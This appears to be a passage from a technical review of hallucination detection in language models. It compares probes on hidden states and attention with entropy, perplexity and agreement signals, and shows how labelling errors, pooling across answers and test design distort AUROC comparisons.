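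Obeso and colleagues optionally train low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of additional weights in the layers below the probe, to make the hidden states easier for the probe to classify. The adapters can also change what the model writes, so training has to include a penalty for altering its output. With a strong penalty, an adapter probe for Llama-3.1-8B still reached an AUROC of 0.89 while the model's token probabilities barely changed.

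The training set contained about 25,000 answers from five models. Most were answers to questions from LongFact or LongFact++, a set ten times larger that adds biographies, court cases and requests for references. The table gives the results on 1,000 LongFact answers from each model, with recall measured at a 10% false alarm rate.

| Signal | Llama-3.3-70B AUROC | Llama-3.3-70B recall | Llama-3.1-8B AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B recall |
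|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Adapter probe | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

Both probes outperformed the other signals by a wide margin on long answers. The gap was much smaller on TriviaQA's short questions, where entropy even beat the linear probe with Llama-3.1-8B, 0.94 to 0.92. The other signals can therefore work well on short questions, but they lose far more accuracy than the linear probe on long answers.

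Labelled training data doesn't seem to explain all of the probes' lead. Obeso and colleagues also asked each model whether particular sentences in its answer contained a hallucination. The models' judgments had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the models on labelled examples of this task helped only slightly. They acknowledge that a better prompt or training procedure might have helped more, but the result suggests that activations contain evidence that doesn't readily show up in a model's answers about its own errors.

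At the threshold in the table, the adapter probe misses 28% of the hallucinated entities and flags 10% of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use. They also tested a system that stops an answer and replaces it with "I don't know" when any token scores above 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it attempted from 28% to 50%. But the model attempted only 19% of the questions, down from 76%, and its number of correct answers fell by more than half.

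The test on long answers also makes the probe's task easier, because Claude has already marked where each entity begins and ends. A live system has to find the entities itself. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained one probe to locate entities in text by Gemma-3-12B and another to judge them, and found that separating the two tasks was critical for reliable detection.

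They then used further probes as rewards to train the model to retract or correct its own errors. Combined with the detection system and the best of 32 attempts at each correction, this reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer errors in the first place. The reward probes read the activations of the original model, not those of the model being trained, which presumably makes them harder to exploit.

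### Why one study finds a large lead and the other parity

| | Han and colleagues | Obeso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Item scored | Claim | Entity |
| Text the probe reads | The extracted claim alone | The original answer |
| Token that sets the score | Last token of the claim | Highest-scoring token of the entity |
| Training data | 1,500 to 4,500 claims on 25 to 75 topics | About 25,000 answers |
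| Test data | Biographies | LongFact answers |
| Strongest agreement signal tested | Closeness, or agreement with stated confidence | Semantic entropy |
| AUROC of a probe on a 70B Llama model | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The choice of signals to compare probes against probably matters most. Both studies found that probes beat semantic entropy. In Han and colleagues' tests, the only signals that matched probes were closeness and the combination of agreement and stated confidence, and Obeso and colleagues tested neither. Obeso and colleagues also left out plain entailment against whole answers, which Bouchard and colleagues found much better than re-asking, and CCP, a token likelihood signal that usually beats perplexity and entropy.

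Their version of semantic entropy may also be unusually weak. It cuts the answer off just before the entity, samples ten continuations of up to twice the entity's length, and groups those with the same meaning. After "She moved to Oslo in", the model might continue with "1921 to study" and "1921 with her sister". These agree on the year, but they would fall into different groups and raise the uncertainty score. The formula also ignores whether the continuations match what the model originally wrote.

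In tests on biographies by Bouchard and colleagues, plain entailment scored 0.10 to 0.16 higher than the best re-asking signal. Adding that margin to the 0.71 for semantic entropy would give an agreement signal a score of 0.81 to 0.87 on LongFact, close to that of the linear probe. This is only a rough guess, because the margin was measured on claims, with other models and a different form of semantic entropy.

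The choice of comparison methods can't explain why the probes themselves scored 0.75 in one study and 0.87 in the other. Nobody has run both designs on the same answers, so the possible causes below are inferences.

Some of the gap probably comes from testing on a different kind of text. The probe that Han and colleagues built for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.80 on held-out LongFact claims but about 0.74 on biographies. That drop is about half of the difference between 0.74 and the 0.85 that Obeso and colleagues measured with the same model. The 0.80 may be slightly too high, though, because claims on one topic could appear in both the training and the held-out data. Obeso and colleagues' probes also did equally well on medical questions, so a change of subject doesn't always reduce performance.

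The amount of training data may matter less than the table suggests. For three further models, Obeso and colleagues trained probes on only 2,000 answers per model, and the linear probes still reached 0.82 to 0.85 on LongFact. But even 2,000 prompts cover far more subjects than 75 topics, and a variety of subjects may help a probe more than the number of labels.

Entities may also be easier to judge than claims. A wrong name or date is a definite error, whereas splitting a sentence can produce claims too vague to label consistently. The answer about Vovin said that he had worked on projects to preserve and promote Ainu culture. The claim that he worked to preserve it is labeled true, but the claim that he worked to promote it is labeled false, and no signal could be expected to predict that distinction. Removing subjective claims generally improved the probes of Han and colleagues.

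However, the two units overlap. When Obeso and colleagues could not trace an error to one name or number, their labels covered a longer phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". Half of the labelled items had five tokens or fewer, but one in ten had 13 or more.

Finally, a probe on the original answer can use everything before the entity, including the question, while an extracted claim loses this context. The context may show that the subject is obscure or that the model has already made mistakes, and both make further errors more likely.

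### Attention-based probes and newer designs

The two main designs use hidden states, but probes can also use attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to a token's hidden state. Shelmanov and colleagues' "uncertainty heads" use these weights. For each token, the head receives the token's attention weights to the few tokens before it, from every layer of the language model, and the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. A small transformer with about 10 million parameters processes these inputs for the whole answer, averages its output over the tokens of a claim, and predicts whether the claim is false.

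On biographies by Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, the head had an AUPRC of 0.66, compared with 0.50 for CCP and 0.54 for SAPLMA, a probe on hidden states. The head added about 5% to the running time, and labels for the 3,300 training prompts cost about $100. Shelmanov and colleagues did not test resampling agreement, so their results don't show whether the head beats it.

Shelmanov and colleagues also trained the same head on different inputs. On held-out biographies, attention and token probabilities gave an AUPRC of 0.64, hidden states alone gave 0.58, and all three together gave only 0.59. The versions with hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while those with attention but no hidden states could train for ten or more. Shelmanov and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of information about the subject matter in hidden states. A head can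 learn that certain subjects tend to go with false claims, which doesn't help on new subjects.

Hidden states may still be a useful source for smaller probes. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B has about 4,000 weights, so it is much less able to memorise its training data than a head with 10 million.

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, Van Dijk (2026) measures how far each attention pattern is from an even spread over the text and feeds the results into a logistic regression. This simple probe was competitive with existing methods at predicting whether answers were correct. The useful signal came mostly from the middle layers and from names and numbers. For answers that include reasoning, *ChainUQ* (2026) scores the conclusion first and then adjusts the score according to how consistent the reasoning is, whereas earlier heads mix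 the two. *Gaokerena* (2026), a family of small medical models for Persian, uses the head of Shelmanov and colleagues because that head needs neither retrieval nor repeated answers.

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, return to extracted claims, with 18 methods, nine datasets and three models. They found that methods based on internal representations often outperform those based on output probabilities. Their own probe, INTRA, avoids having to choose one token and one layer. In each layer of the model's middle third, it takes a weighted average of the hidden states of all the claim's tokens, with weights learned in training, and a linear probe turns the average into a probability $p_l$. The final score combines the layers:

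$$\text{INTRA} = \sum_{l} \beta_l \, q(p_l) + b.$$

The function $q$ puts the probabilities from different layers on a common scale, and the layer weights $\beta_l$ come from a regression on separate training data. INTRA had the best average result in the study. Vazhentsev and colleagues left out resampling agreement because it requires the original prompt, which is missing when a claim can come from any source.

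### What a probe measures

Probes also work on text that another model wrote, so they do not depend on detecting the model's doubt as it writes. Obeso and colleagues trained an adapter probe for each of five models and tested it on answers by the other four. AUROC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. The source of the training text also mattered little, since a probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about equally well whether it was trained on that model's answers or on those of Llama-3.1-8B.

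Han and colleagues found similar transfer within the Llama family. A probe on the 3-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.73 on that model's own claims and 0.70 on claims by the 405-billion-parameter model. Transfer to other families was weaker. The probes scored between 0.62 and 0.71 on claims by GPT-4o-mini. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.73 on claims by InstructGPT, 0.70 on those by ChatGPT and 0.63 on those by PerplexityAI. PerplexityAI writes from search results, so its errors may depend less on which facts are hard for language models to recall.

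A probe can therefore work without any trace of the writing model's uncertainty. One explanation is that the activations reflect whether a claim fits what the reading model learned in training, which would let the probe check facts without external sources. The alternative is that the probe learns recognisable features of false claims, such as very precise dates or references to obscure publications. Under either explanation, probes should transfer well between models.

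The true and false statements in the test by Mahaut and colleagues differed only in the final name, which is evidence against an explanation based purely on style. But a true pair such as Victor Hugo and France appears together in training text far more often than a false one. A probe could score well by detecting that association rather than whether the statement is true.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tests error detection on SimpleQA questions. Every method tested, including linear probes, perplexity and entropy, became worse at detecting wrong answers as the association between the entities involved grew stronger. The models' stated confidence also rose with the association. If a biography places a scientist at the wrong one of two universities that are both often mentioned with her name, a probe and the other signals may therefore all miss the error.

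A probe's score also depends on how a statement is worded. When Mahaut and colleagues rephrased each statement about eight times, the overall ranking stayed stable, but the scores for some individual facts varied widely, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. When probes score extracted claims, the program that splits the answer also rewords it, so using a different program could lower a trusted claim's score enough to make it doubtful.

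Some evidence suggests that the features a probe uses also influence what the model writes. Han and colleagues picked five numbers in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B that had large weights in the probe, and held them at extreme values while the model wrote ten biographies. Most of these values were about two standard deviations beyond the average for true claims. The share of correct claims rose from 60% to 66%, and three other models improved by 2 to 4 percentage points. Ten biographies are a small sample, and the model may just have mentioned safer facts.

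A probe can do very well alone and still add almost nothing to a good detector that uses only the model's output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) argue in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* that most studies compare probes with baselines that are too simple. They combined the information available from a model's output into one strong detector. Adding hidden states to it raised AUROC by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions but by only about 0.004 on open-ended ones.

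## How errors in the truth labels bias the comparison

Every AUROC in the preceding sections compares a signal with labels that are sometimes wrong. Even the human annotators of the FActScore biographies sometimes disagreed with one another. If label errors are related to a signal, they can put the wrong signal first. Otherwise, they make every signal look weaker but, given enough claims, don't change the signals' order.

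### Errors unrelated to the signal

Let $a$ be the share of "supported" labels that are correct, $b$ the share of "not supported" labels that are correct, and $A$ the AUROC the signal would have with perfect labels. AUROC compares pairs made of one claim labelled supported and one labelled not supported. If some labels are wrong, such a pair can contain any combination of true and false claims.

| Claim labelled supported | Claim labelled not supported | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
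|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | $ab$ | $A$ |
| true | true | $a(1-b)$ | 0.5 |
| false | false | $(1-a)b$ | 0.5 |
| false | true | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $1-A$ |

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive the observed AUROC by multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows. The sum simplifies to

$$A_{\text{observed}} = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(a + b - 1).$$

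Suppose 95% of the "supported" labels and 80% of the "not supported" labels are correct. The last factor is then 0.75. A signal with an AUROC of 0.90 appears to score 0.80, and one with 0.70 appears to score 0.65. The better signal still comes first, but its lead shrinks from 0.20 to 0.15, so a small sample is more likely to reverse the order by chance.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula, $A(1-2p) + p$, for the observed AUROC when a checker flips each label with probability $p$. The two formulas agree when half of the claims are true. When false claims are rare, the same error rate biases the observed AUROC more, because true claims mislabelled as false begin to outnumber the claims that are actually false. The table assumes that the checker mislabels 10% of the true claims and 10%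 of the false ones.

| Share of claims that are true | "Not supported" labels that are correct | Observed AUROC of a signal that deserves 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 70% | 79% | 0.80 |
| 92% | 44% | 0.67 |

Label errors can therefore make a signal look worse on a more accurate model. For example, one agreement signal in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues had a lower AUROC with GPT-4o (0.72) than with the less accurate GPT-4o-mini (0.77). If their checker mislabelled 10% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, a signal that worked equally well on both models would have scored 0.77 with GPT-4o-mini and about 0.70 with GPT-4o, so label errors alone could explain the difference.

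Real labeling mistakes are probably less harmful than random label flips at the same rate. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares random flips with labels from a language model and from annotators who disagreed with their colleagues. Random flips made detectors look worse than they were because the flips also changed the labels of easy cases, which the detectors had judged correctly. People and language models make more of their mistakes on difficult cases, where a detector's score is often uncertain too. But this means that real mistakes, unlike random flips, are related to the signal.

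### Errors related to the signal

Label errors are related to a signal if mislabelled claims tend to score higher or lower than correctly labelled claims with the same actual truth value. The signal looks better than it is if a checker marks low-scoring true claims as false, and worse if it marks high-scoring true claims as false.

Santilli and colleagues show how answer length can cause labeling errors. Many studies of short answers label an answer correct if it shares enough words with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the answer scores 0.29 on ROUGE-L F1, a common measure of overlap. That is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the correct answer is labeled wrong. The longer answer also tends to have a lower sequence probability, which makes sequence probability appear to be a good signal of error even though the lower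 value is only due to length.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight signals with seven ways of labelling answers, on four question sets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. The ranking of the signals changed with the labelling method. Two baselines that only counted the tokens or characters in an answer performed comparably to real signals under word-overlap labels, but came last when a language model judged the answers. Four people rated each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the labels from language-model judges matched these ratings better than word-overlap labels did.

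Studies of long answers mostly use language models as checkers, so this bias should be smaller there. Santilli and colleagues warn of another bias when the same model supplies both the labels and the signal. In the study by Bouchard and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Flash labelled claims and also rated its own, although it was given a Wikipedia article for the labelling. Its verbalized confidence worked no better than that of GPT-4o-mini or Llama 4 Maverick, so it had no obvious advantage. The risk is greater when the checker has no evidence. If the checker and the model under test treat the same false claim as true, the claim is labelled "supported" and the model's confidence is high, so the signal is scored as correct.

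*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) is the most detailed comparison with human labels. It tested seven signals on short answers by four Llama and Qwen models, using 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, which includes ambiguous questions. A person labelled every answer, and the automatic checkers ranged from exact word matching to GPT-5.4-mini. The paper calls a checker good if its F1 score against the human labels exceeds 0.7 and bad if it is below 0.3. F1 combines the share of a checker's "correct" verdicts that are right with the share of correct answers it marks as correct. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA for the signals that rank best and worst under the human labels. Non-contradiction is an agreement signal.

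| Model | Signal | Human labels | Good checkers | Bad checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Verbalized confidence (best) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Llama 8B | Non-contradiction (worst) | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 7B | Non-contradiction (best) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 7B | Entropy (worst) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.96 |

When inaccurate checkers labeled Qwen's answers, entropy rose from last place to an average rank of 1.3. Label errors unrelated to the signal cannot raise an AUROC from 0.67 to 0.96. Answer length is a likely cause, since exact matching rejects long answers and the entropy of a whole answer tends to grow with its length.

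With good checkers, the best signal's AUROC fell by an average of 0.04 over the 12 combinations of model and question set, while the worst signal's barely changed. Ilia and Aziz conclude that label errors distort the results of the most informative signals most. The formula for unrelated errors predicts much the same pattern, because a high AUROC has further to fall towards 0.5. Selection may also explain part of the loss, since the signal that ranks first on 100 answers has probably been a little lucky and would tend to score lower under any other set of labels. Still, checkers with similar F1 scores of 0.8 to 0.9 ranked the signals differently, so a checker's accuracy alone doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

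Few researchers check their automatic labels for errors. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used automatic labels, but only 14 of those compared the labels with human judgements.

Nobody has repeated this exercise on a large set of claims from long answers. The closest case is a human evaluation of 100 claims by Fadeeva and colleagues, in which CCP scored slightly higher against human labels than against FActScore's. The difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is too small to show whether the order of the signals would change.

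### Sources that lack a true fact

For long answers, an incomplete reference source may be a more serious problem than length. The true claims missing from it are mostly obscure details, which also tend to score low on several signals, including agreement.

An invented example shows how far this can distort a ranking. Two signals each give claims either a high or a low score. One detects only whether a fact is familiar, while the other perfectly separates true claims from false ones.

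| Claims | Number | Label | Familiarity signal | Truth signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and in the source | 60 | supported | high | high |
| True but missing from the source | 20 | not supported | low | high |
| False | 20 | not supported | low | low |

Switching from correct labels to labels from the incomplete source raises the familiarity signal's AUROC from 0.88 to 1.00 and lowers the truth signal's from 1.00 to 0.75.

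Checking against the whole web instead of Wikipedia reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Obeso and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 web search but counted any entity the model could not verify as hallucinated, a rule that can mislabel true but obscure facts. Leaving unverifiable cases out of the test would also leave out many fabrications, because a search will rarely turn up a page that denies the existence of an invented journal article.

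A checker may also label subjective claims, such as "she was a gifted painter", more or less at random, which pulls every AUROC towards 0.5. If it consistently rejects them, this makes agreement signals look worse, since a model may well repeat general praise in every new answer. Bouchard and colleagues therefore had reason to exclude subjective claims. But a language model usually decides which claims are subjective, and if it also removes vague factual claims, the remaining claims are easier to classify than those in a real answer.

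### The audit of the entity labels

Obeso and colleagues checked their labels more closely than most researchers do. These checks matter because the team reports the largest lead for probes and used labels from the same annotator for both training and testing.

A person checked 50 labelled entities with web search and agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of them. With so few entities, the real rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. Obeso and colleagues then ran a larger test, in which a language model rewrote Wikipedia passages in a conversational style and inserted subtle mistakes, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations. In 100 of these texts, Claude caught 729 of the 904 inserted errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

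These rates seem at first to contradict the published results, in which the adapter probe reached an AUROC of 0.90. If Claude had labelled the missed errors "supported", and its mistakes were unrelated to the probe, even a perfect detector could not exceed about 0.82, whatever the share of false entities.

However, the calculation is wrong about the missed errors. Whenever Claude marked an entity that overlapped with an inserted error, it labelled the entity as hallucinated. It did not mark the other 175 errors. Those errors would drop out of the test because Obeso and colleagues score only marked entities, so the ceiling would depend only on the false flags. The following figures use the 15.8% rate and again assume that the mistakes are unrelated to the probe.

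| Share of marked entities that are false | "Hallucinated" labels that are correct | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 0.81 |
| 30% | 73% | 0.87 |
| 40% | 81% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 86% | 0.93 |

An AUROC of 0.90 is therefore possible only if at least about 40% of the entities are false. The adapter probe for Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.93 on LongFact++, which would require nearly half to be false. With an imperfect detector, the share of false entities would have to be higher. If fewer entities were false, either Claude wrongly flagged entities less often on ordinary answers than in the test, or its wrong flags were related to the probe's scores.

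Obeso and colleagues expect labels on ordinary answers to be less accurate, since facts from Wikipedia are easier to verify. The language model that rewrote the passages may have introduced errors of its own, which would support the first explanation because some of the "false" flags would then be right. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen but did not observe it.

The second explanation seems plausible because the prompt instructed Claude to be sceptical of very specific or obscure claims and to choose "Insufficient Information" if it could not confirm them. A probe trained on the resulting labels could learn to rate obscure details as less likely to be true, even when they are true. Relabelling 224 answers with Claude Opus 4 raised the probes' AUROC by about 0.01, so the probes had not merely learned Claude Sonnet 4's particular labelling patterns. But both annotators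 come from the same company and may label claims in many of the same ways.

Such errors could exaggerate the lead of probes but are unlikely to explain all of it. Suppose 30% of the marked entities are false, so that about 27% of the "hallucinated" labels are wrong. If a probe scored all these mislabelled entities below every supported entity, while perplexity ranked them at random, the probe would gain 0.13. If it scored the mislabelled entity lower in only 70% of those comparisons, it would gain about 0.05. The linear probe's measured lead over perplexity on Llama-3.3-70B was 0.16.

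Unmarked errors could also make every signal look better than it would if the test included all the errors in an answer. If Claude overlooks the most plausible mistakes, the test omits the ones that are hardest to detect.

### Ways to check and reduce the damage

Human audits can change the outcome of a close comparison. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares two automatic judges, JEV and GPT-6, on 240 answers from HaluEval, a dataset labelled for hallucination. JEV was slightly more accurate against the original labels, 87.5% to 86.7%, but after human reviewers replaced 28 labels, GPT-6 led 98.3% to 95.8%. The reviewed answers were not a random sample. Of the 26 answers on which both judges contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the judges on 24. Reviewing mainly such disagreements tends to raise scores, because labels that are wrong in the same way as a judge go uncorrected.

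A random audit of both kinds of label avoids this problem and gives estimates of $a$ and $b$. One can then invert the formula to recover the AUROC that a signal would have with perfect labels, but only if the errors are unrelated to the signal. To test that assumption, one can compare the signal's scores on mislabelled claims with its scores on correctly labelled claims that have the same truth value. Ilia and Aziz do this by plotting signals' scores for each kind of checker error. They found that a fairly small number of human labels was enough to tell good checkers from bad ones on their questions. They also recommend testing, for each new set of signals, whether a checker's labels rank the signals in the same order as human labels do.

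Using several checkers makes it harder to favour a signal, by accident or on purpose, through the choice of labels. To test how much that choice can matter, Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the labelling method that gave each signal its best results. The probability of the least likely token then ranked among the top three signals on 50% of the question sets, compared with 12.5% when the labels came from averaging several language-model judges. For perplexity, the share rose from 12.5% to 44%.

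Their remedy is to compute AUROC separately with each judge's labels and average the results, varying both the judge model and its instructions. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04, which is larger than many of the differences between signals in the earlier sections. Averaging over four judges roughly halved it. Averaging cannot remove errors that all judges share, such as rejecting a true fact that none of them can find. Discarding answers on which judges disagree, as Dentan and colleagues did, is no better, because it makes the test easier.

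Tasks with one exact answer need no judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest code, mathematics and text with fixed constraints, and Amit and colleagues built their SALT benchmark from long problems that a program can grade piece by piece. These labels contain no errors, but the tasks depend much less on recalling facts, so a signal that ranks parts of a calculation well may still fail on a biography.

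## How test conditions change which signal wins

Even with perfect labels, the design of a test can change which signal ranks first. Studies differ in which claims they compare with each other, how much help each signal gets, and how they turn scores into a result.

### How pooling flatters a signal

Suppose a model writes two biographies with ten claims each. Nine of the claims about a famous person are true, but only two of the claims about an obscure person are. A signal that gives every claim about the famous person a score of 1 and every claim about the obscure person a score of 0 can't separate true claims from false ones within either biography.

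There are 11 true claims and nine false ones, which makes 99 pairs of one true and one false claim.

| True claim is about | False claim is about | Pairs | Order | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| famous person | obscure person | 72 | right | 72 |
| famous person | famous person | 9 | tied | 4.5 |
| obscure person | obscure person | 16 | tied | 8 |
| obscure person | famous person | 2 | wrong | 0 |

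The pooled AUROC is 84.5 / 99 = 0.85, which would be higher than that of most signals in the earlier sections. The within-answer AUROC is 0.5, because all claims in a biography have the same score.

Suppose a second signal ranks a true claim above a false one 70% of the time, whoever the claims are about. It scores 0.70 on both measures, which is 0.15 below the first signal on the pooled measure and 0.20 above it on the within-answer measure. Only the second signal would help someone reading one of the biographies tell its true claims from its false ones.

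Pooled AUROC is a weighted average of two parts:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w \, A_{\text{same}} + (1 - w) \, A_{\text{different}}.$$

Here $w$ is the share of pairs in which both claims come from the same answer, and the two values of $A$ are the success rates for pairs from the same answer and from different answers. In the example, $w$ is 25 / 99, or about a quarter. With 500 biographies that all had the same numbers of true and false claims, it would be 1 / 500, and almost all of the pooled AUROC would come from comparing claims about different people. A signal can do well in those comparisons by separating true claims from false ones, but also by giving lower confidence to claims about people the model has learned little about.

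Pooled AUROC is the right measure for an editor who wants to find the 100 most doubtful claims in a thousand articles. Within-answer AUROC is more relevant for a reader checking one answer, though it can't show whether a signal would wrongly flag claims in an answer without errors.

The difference also appears in real data. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sampled many responses to each mathematics or science question from five open reasoning models, then used four formulas to compute certainty from the token probabilities. With every model and formula, certainty was better at identifying the questions that the model tended to get right than at separating right from wrong responses to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, separating responses to the same question by certainty was close to guessing under all four formulas. The study used whole responses,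 so the size of the effect could differ for claims within one answer.

Amit and colleagues report both pooled and within-answer AUROC for more than 50 models. For single items, such as one number in a matrix, many of the within-answer scores were between 0.45 and 0.7. They take the names "macro" and "micro" from *CLUE* (2024), which also reports two versions. In *CLUE*, a baseline text classifier scored 0.06 higher on the macro version than on the micro version for one set of questions, and about the same on both for another.

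The studies of biographies and LongFact answers in the earlier sections generally give one AUROC per model and test set, as does *IUQ* (2026), a newer method for scoring claims. These figures most likely pool claims from different answers, since standard software computes AUROC from a single list of scores and labels. How well the signals rank claims within one answer is therefore largely unknown.

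Pooling claims across answers may also favour some families of signals over others. A probe can reduce its training loss by learning that claims about obscure people are usually false. Agreement signals also depend on the subject, because a model's answers about an obscure person tend to vary throughout. We can't tell which family gains more without results that compare claims within the same answer.

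### Labelled examples

Probes learn from thousands of labelled claims, while most other methods use none. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) compares 19 methods, only two of which need labelled data for training. Comparing probes with unlabelled methods is fair if a company already has labels and wants to know which detector works best with them. But a researcher who wants to know whether activations contain more evidence than token probabilities or repeated answers has to train a classifier on each source with the same labels.

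The closest existing tests give mixed evidence. Results from Obeso and colleagues suggest that labels alone don't explain why probes do better, while results from Li, Ma and Wang suggest that, on open-ended questions, hidden states add little to a strong detector trained on the model's output.

Signals that need no training can still benefit from labels. A researcher who tests several versions of a signal and reports the best one has used the test labels to choose it. Setting a threshold also requires labels. Bakman and colleagues used 500 labelled trivia questions to choose thresholds that should catch a given share of wrong answers, then measured the share caught on 1,000 other questions from the same dataset. With Llama-3-8B, most methods missed the target by less than 0.05 on average, but verbalized confidence missed it by 0.17.

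In *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026) scored answers to questions about images, sound and video. Their combined score worked with as few as 25 labelled examples, but was hardly better than choosing one signal in advance.

### Help from outside models

Many signals for long answers rely on a second language model. Bouchard and colleagues note that the models that split answers, merge duplicate claims and write questions can all be different models from the one that wrote the answer. A second model can add knowledge that the original model lacks.

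Suppose the claim is that a painter moved to Oslo in 1921, and a new answer dates the move to the year of her first exhibition. A judge may mark the new answer as supporting the claim if it has learned that the exhibition was in 1921, but not otherwise. The agreement score then depends partly on what the judge has learned. A splitter can cause a similar problem if it corrects a wrong date without flagging the change, because the signal then scores a claim that the model never made.

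*Atomic Calibration* used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to judge agreement for all of the models, so Mistral and Qwen had help from another model but Llama did not. Among these three, agreement still beat P(True) by the most for Llama, so the judge's additional knowledge probably doesn't explain that lead.

A more direct check would be to ask the helper whether each claim is true without showing it any new answers. If its verdicts separate true from false claims as well as the agreement score does, the new answers may add little.

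Some signals also come from the internal states of a model other than the one that wrote the answer, much like the proxy probabilities that Fadeeva and colleagues criticize. Ghinassi and colleagues used the internal states of the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5 for answers by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, whose own states are not public.

### Sample budgets and adapted baselines

The number of new answers varies widely between studies. *IUQ* used five per subject, while *Atomic Calibration* used 20. Agreement improves only slightly after the first five answers, so this difference is unlikely to reverse a large lead. It has a greater effect on the computation required. If agreement uses 20 new answers, a fair comparison could spend the same computation on measuring P(True) for several rewordings of each claim.

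Results from Merdjanovska and colleagues show why comparisons of confidence signals should report compute alongside accuracy. On their classification tasks, asking Qwen3-32B for its confidence once gave an AUROC of 0.661 and took 1.7 times the compute of a plain classification. Averaging the stated confidence over four samples raised AUROC to 0.678 but took 6.8 times the compute. Asking the model for its two best guesses, each with a probability, gave an AUROC of 0.689 with only 2.3 times the compute.

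Researchers designed many signals for short answers. To apply one to a claim in a long answer, they can turn the claim into a question, sample new endings for the sentence, or compute the signal from the claim's own tokens. Bakman and colleagues found that these adapted methods work less well on long answers than the originals do on short ones.

Readers can therefore tell little about a baseline's strength from its name. In the earlier sections, the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from about 0.6 to above 0.8, with different procedures as well as different models and texts. A researcher who tunes a new method for long answers but only quickly adapts an older one will usually find that the new method scores higher.

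Signals may score different text. Ghinassi and colleagues sampled six answers to each question and kept the most common one. When answers tied for most common, each method used its own scores to choose between them. Ties occurred on 28.9% of the questions with Gemini and 14.2% with MiniCPM, and on any of these the methods could have judged different answers. Claim-level studies have the same problem if a signal skips claims it cannot match to the original words.

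### The share of false claims

Suppose a signal flags 60% of false claims and 10% of true ones in every test set. Its AUROC can stay the same across these sets, but the share of flagged claims that are false rises with the share of false claims in the set.

| Share of claims that are false | Flagged claims that are false | Unflagged claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 69% |
| 30% | 72% | 84% |
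| 8% | 34% | 96% |

AUPRC averages precision, the percentage of selected claims that belong to the positive class, over many thresholds. As errors become rarer, it tends to rise if true claims are the positive class and to fall if false claims are the positive class, as they are in the tests by Shelmanov and colleagues. A score of 0.66 for finding false claims can therefore represent better detection than a score of 0.90 for finding true ones.

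Bakman and colleagues chose the prediction rejection ratio as their main metric partly for this reason. They reject the least confident items first, measure the accuracy of the rest, and take the area under the resulting curve. With $S$ for the signal's area, $R$ for the area under random rejection and $O$ for the area under perfect rejection, the ratio is

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{S - R}{O - R}.$$

If 70% of the claims are true, $R$ is 0.70 and $O$ is about 0.95. A signal with an area of 0.85 then has a ratio of 0.60, so it achieves 60% of the possible improvement over random rejection. The ratio makes results easier to compare across test sets, although a set with very few false claims still gives a noisy estimate.

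### Prompts and wording

Whether token likelihood or verbalized confidence better separates true from false claims also depends on the prompt used to compute the token probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026) tested this in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, which first appeared as *Asking Is Not Enough*, with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of short questions. Each model answered a question and stated the probability that its answer was right. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the truth label fixed, and computed the probability of the answer's tokens under different prompts, including a bare request for an answer and the original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability.

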